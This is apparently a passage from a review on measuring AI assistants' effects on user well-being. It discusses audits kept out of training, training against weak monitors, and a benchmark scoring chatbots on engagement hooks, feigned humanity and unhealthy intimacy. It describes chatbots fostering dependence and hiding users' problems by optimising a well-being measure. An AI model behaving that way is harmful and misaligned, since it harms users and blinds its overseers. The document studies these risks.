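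The signal that is easiest to collect is only as good as the link between those features and people's lives, which researchers would have to establish first. The one that is hardest to collect measures something closer to what matters, but it relies on the user's judgement after months of contact with the assistant. In the example of Alice and her diet, the soothed Alice would report no regrets. An assistant trained to reduce regret could therefore learn to soothe people instead of helping them choose well.

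Asking people also affects them. *Constructive Alignment* reviews research showing that stated preferences depend on how a question is worded and on whether people choose, rate or price the options. If the writing assistant asked every Sunday whether the user was becoming more independent, the question might lead some users to practise more. Limits that people set in advance, and costly signals such as the button in Shirali's model, also affect the people who use them, but they at least let those people object to what they keep choosing.

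Because surveys are scarce, Mitchell and colleagues discuss training models to estimate people's psychological state from what they write. The models would need to consider timing, since someone who raises ten worrying signs in a single conversation may just be exploring the topic, while the same ten spread over ten weekly sessions may indicate a growing problem. They propose turning such measures into training rewards or constraints, but warn that the estimates are weak and that people who don't mention a symptom may still have it.

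That warning is more serious if the estimate is used as the training reward. A chatbot trained to raise its users' estimated well-being could learn to steer them away from talking about their problems. Their messages would look healthier, and the developer would lose the evidence that something was wrong.

### Keeping some measures out of training

A developer can avoid this by using well-being measures only to audit the assistant. If training has not optimised a measure, the developer can still use it to detect that training has gone wrong. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, because the behaviour that survives is whatever the monitor fails to detect. Training against a well-being questionnaire could likewise leave behaviour that the questionnaire fails to detect.

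*Position* proposes using follow-up surveys first for evaluation, then for training once researchers have validated them. But a measure may stop being valid once someone optimises it, as the hearts on Meta's chatbot suggest. A developer could reduce this risk by training on one measure and auditing with others. For the writing assistant, the developer could train on the teacher's forecasts and audit by checking the quality of unaided writing.

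*AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) uses a similar division in a simulation. A language model acting as a teacher follows a simulated student's reasoning and decides whether, when and how to step in. The researchers measure whether this helps the student with the current problem and, separately, whether the student can then solve new related problems. A teacher that supplied every answer could do well on the first measure and badly on the second. Simulated students make the test quick to repeat, but someone would still have to check that real students respond the same way.

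Audits can also become targets. If a developer tested 20 versions every quarter and always launched the one with the best audit result, it would select for that result, much as OpenAI's trials selected a version that users liked. Using the audit only to reject versions that did harm would select for it less strongly. The developer would also have to wait months for each result, which is a serious drawback for a company that releases several models a year.

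### Testing for engagement-seeking behaviour

Some warning signs appear much sooner, in the replies themselves. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for them, built with advice from psychologists and people who work on online safety. A chatbot fails if it pretends to be human, encourages unhealthy intimacy, or uses "engagement hooks", tactics that prolong a conversation, encourage return visits or foster emotional dependence beyond what the user asked for.

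The test has 969 opening messages and 3,147 checks. The researchers took a third of the messages directly from real conversations with ChatGPT and had language models write the rest based on other real messages. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, judged the replies.

| Model | Released | Checks failed |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | early 2025 | 67.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 27.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 28.6% |
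| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 19.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | September 2026 | 13.8% |

The researchers chose messages that were likely to provoke failures, so these rates don't show how often the models behave this way in ordinary use. The differences between models are more informative. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are more capable than Grok 4.7 but failed more often, and giving a model more time to think barely changed how often it failed. The behaviour therefore seems to depend more on what developers train for than on how capable their models are.

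The opening messages were public before the September models came out, so developers could have trained on them. To check, Huang and colleagues withheld 229 conversations of two to five turns. Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra still had the lowest failure rates on these, failing 20.1% and 24.0% of checks, which suggests their improvement was real.

The rewriting policy could get a perfect score while its user gradually stopped writing, because the writing assistant can rewrite a paragraph without flattering the user, claiming to have feelings or asking the user to come back tomorrow. The test also leaves out notifications, time limits and anything else that shows only in the product as a whole or over a longer period. It is best at catching an assistant that seeks engagement openly. If a developer removed only the behaviour the test detects, users could still become dependent on the assistant in ways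 that look like good service.

### Developers' rules and what outsiders can check

Developers have written some of these aims into the rules they publish for their models. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude tells the model not to foster engagement or reliance that isn't in the person's genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, so Claude can write code for someone who doesn't want to learn programming. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section to its equivalent document, the Model Spec, to discourage language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant.

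Anthropic's rule applies more directly to the writing assistant, since the user risks losing a skill rather than becoming emotionally attached. On day one, a user who wants to learn would probably not endorse having every paragraph rewritten. By day 90, the same user might sincerely endorse it, and the rule doesn't settle which judgement should count.

Both documents mainly describe how a model should behave in a conversation. A company could have two models that follow its rules in every reply and still choose between them by counting return visits.

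Outsiders can test some of these commitments much better than others.

| Commitment | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|
| The model doesn't flatter users or prolong conversations | Test its replies, as Huang and colleagues did |
| People who use it for months are no worse off | Run trials, but only with the versions and settings that the company makes available |
| The company doesn't train or select models for return visits | Very little without access to its records |

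Mitchell and colleagues note that companies hold most of the data on how people use chatbots over long periods. Users can donate their conversations to researchers, but these don't show what the company rewarded or which versions it rejected.

*Position* therefore asks providers to disclose what each mode is optimised for, such as engagement, immediate satisfaction or longer-term outcomes, and to repeat the same well-being tests after every major update. Lange's duty of candour would require much the same of developers. To check this disclosure, an auditor would need the reward formula, the measures the company used to decide each launch, and the results for versions it chose not to release.
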